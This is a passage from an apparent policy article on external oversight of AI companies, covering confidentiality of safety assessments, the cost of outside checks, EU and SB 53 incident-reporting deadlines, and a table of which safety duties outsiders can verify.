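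Confidentiality is a more serious problem because details of a model's design are valuable to competitors, and a full account of a security flaw could help attackers. Companies can deal with much of this by having assessors work on their premises and by removing secrets before publication. The assessor should then be free to explain how the removals affect the conclusions, as Apollo's terms allow. Under the EU's approach, the regulator gets an unredacted report, apart from national security exceptions, and the public gets a summary.

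Outside checks also cost money and, more importantly, take up the time of people who are already busy. The METR investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers while the company was still investigating the breach. Explaining data took those researchers away from fixing the problem. Staged deadlines like those in the EU code help. A company has five days after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach to report the basic facts, and until 60 days after resolving the incident to submit a full account.

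The cost is harder for a small company to justify, so the code simplifies several duties for smaller firms. For OpenAI, $400,000 of credits is a minor expense. Experts told Fortune that the compute for OpenAI's own investigation probably cost at least ten times as much.

### What an outsider could check today

| Duty or promise | Where it comes from | Who could check it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
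| Publish a safety framework | SB 53 | Anyone |
| Publish a safety report with each new model | SB 53 | Anyone, by comparing dates |
| Have a board committee oversee risk | EU code's model structure; White House accord | Anyone, if the company names it, but not whether it ever objects |
| Bring in outside evaluators | EU code; White House accord | Anyone, if they or the company disclose it |
| Give evaluators enough time | EU code | The evaluators and the AI Office |
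| Give risk staff enough compute | EU code | The AI Office in part, mainly for evaluation teams |
| Report serious incidents on time | EU code; SB 53 | The regulator that should receive the report |
| Don't punish staff who report dangers | SB 53; EU code | A court or regulator with access to the personnel file |

The public can check whether documents and committees exist, but can find out little about how much compute and time safety teams get. Companies could change this without any new law. Signatories of the EU code already have to describe the resources they give evaluators for each model, so they could also state in every system card how many working days and GPU-hours each group of testers had.
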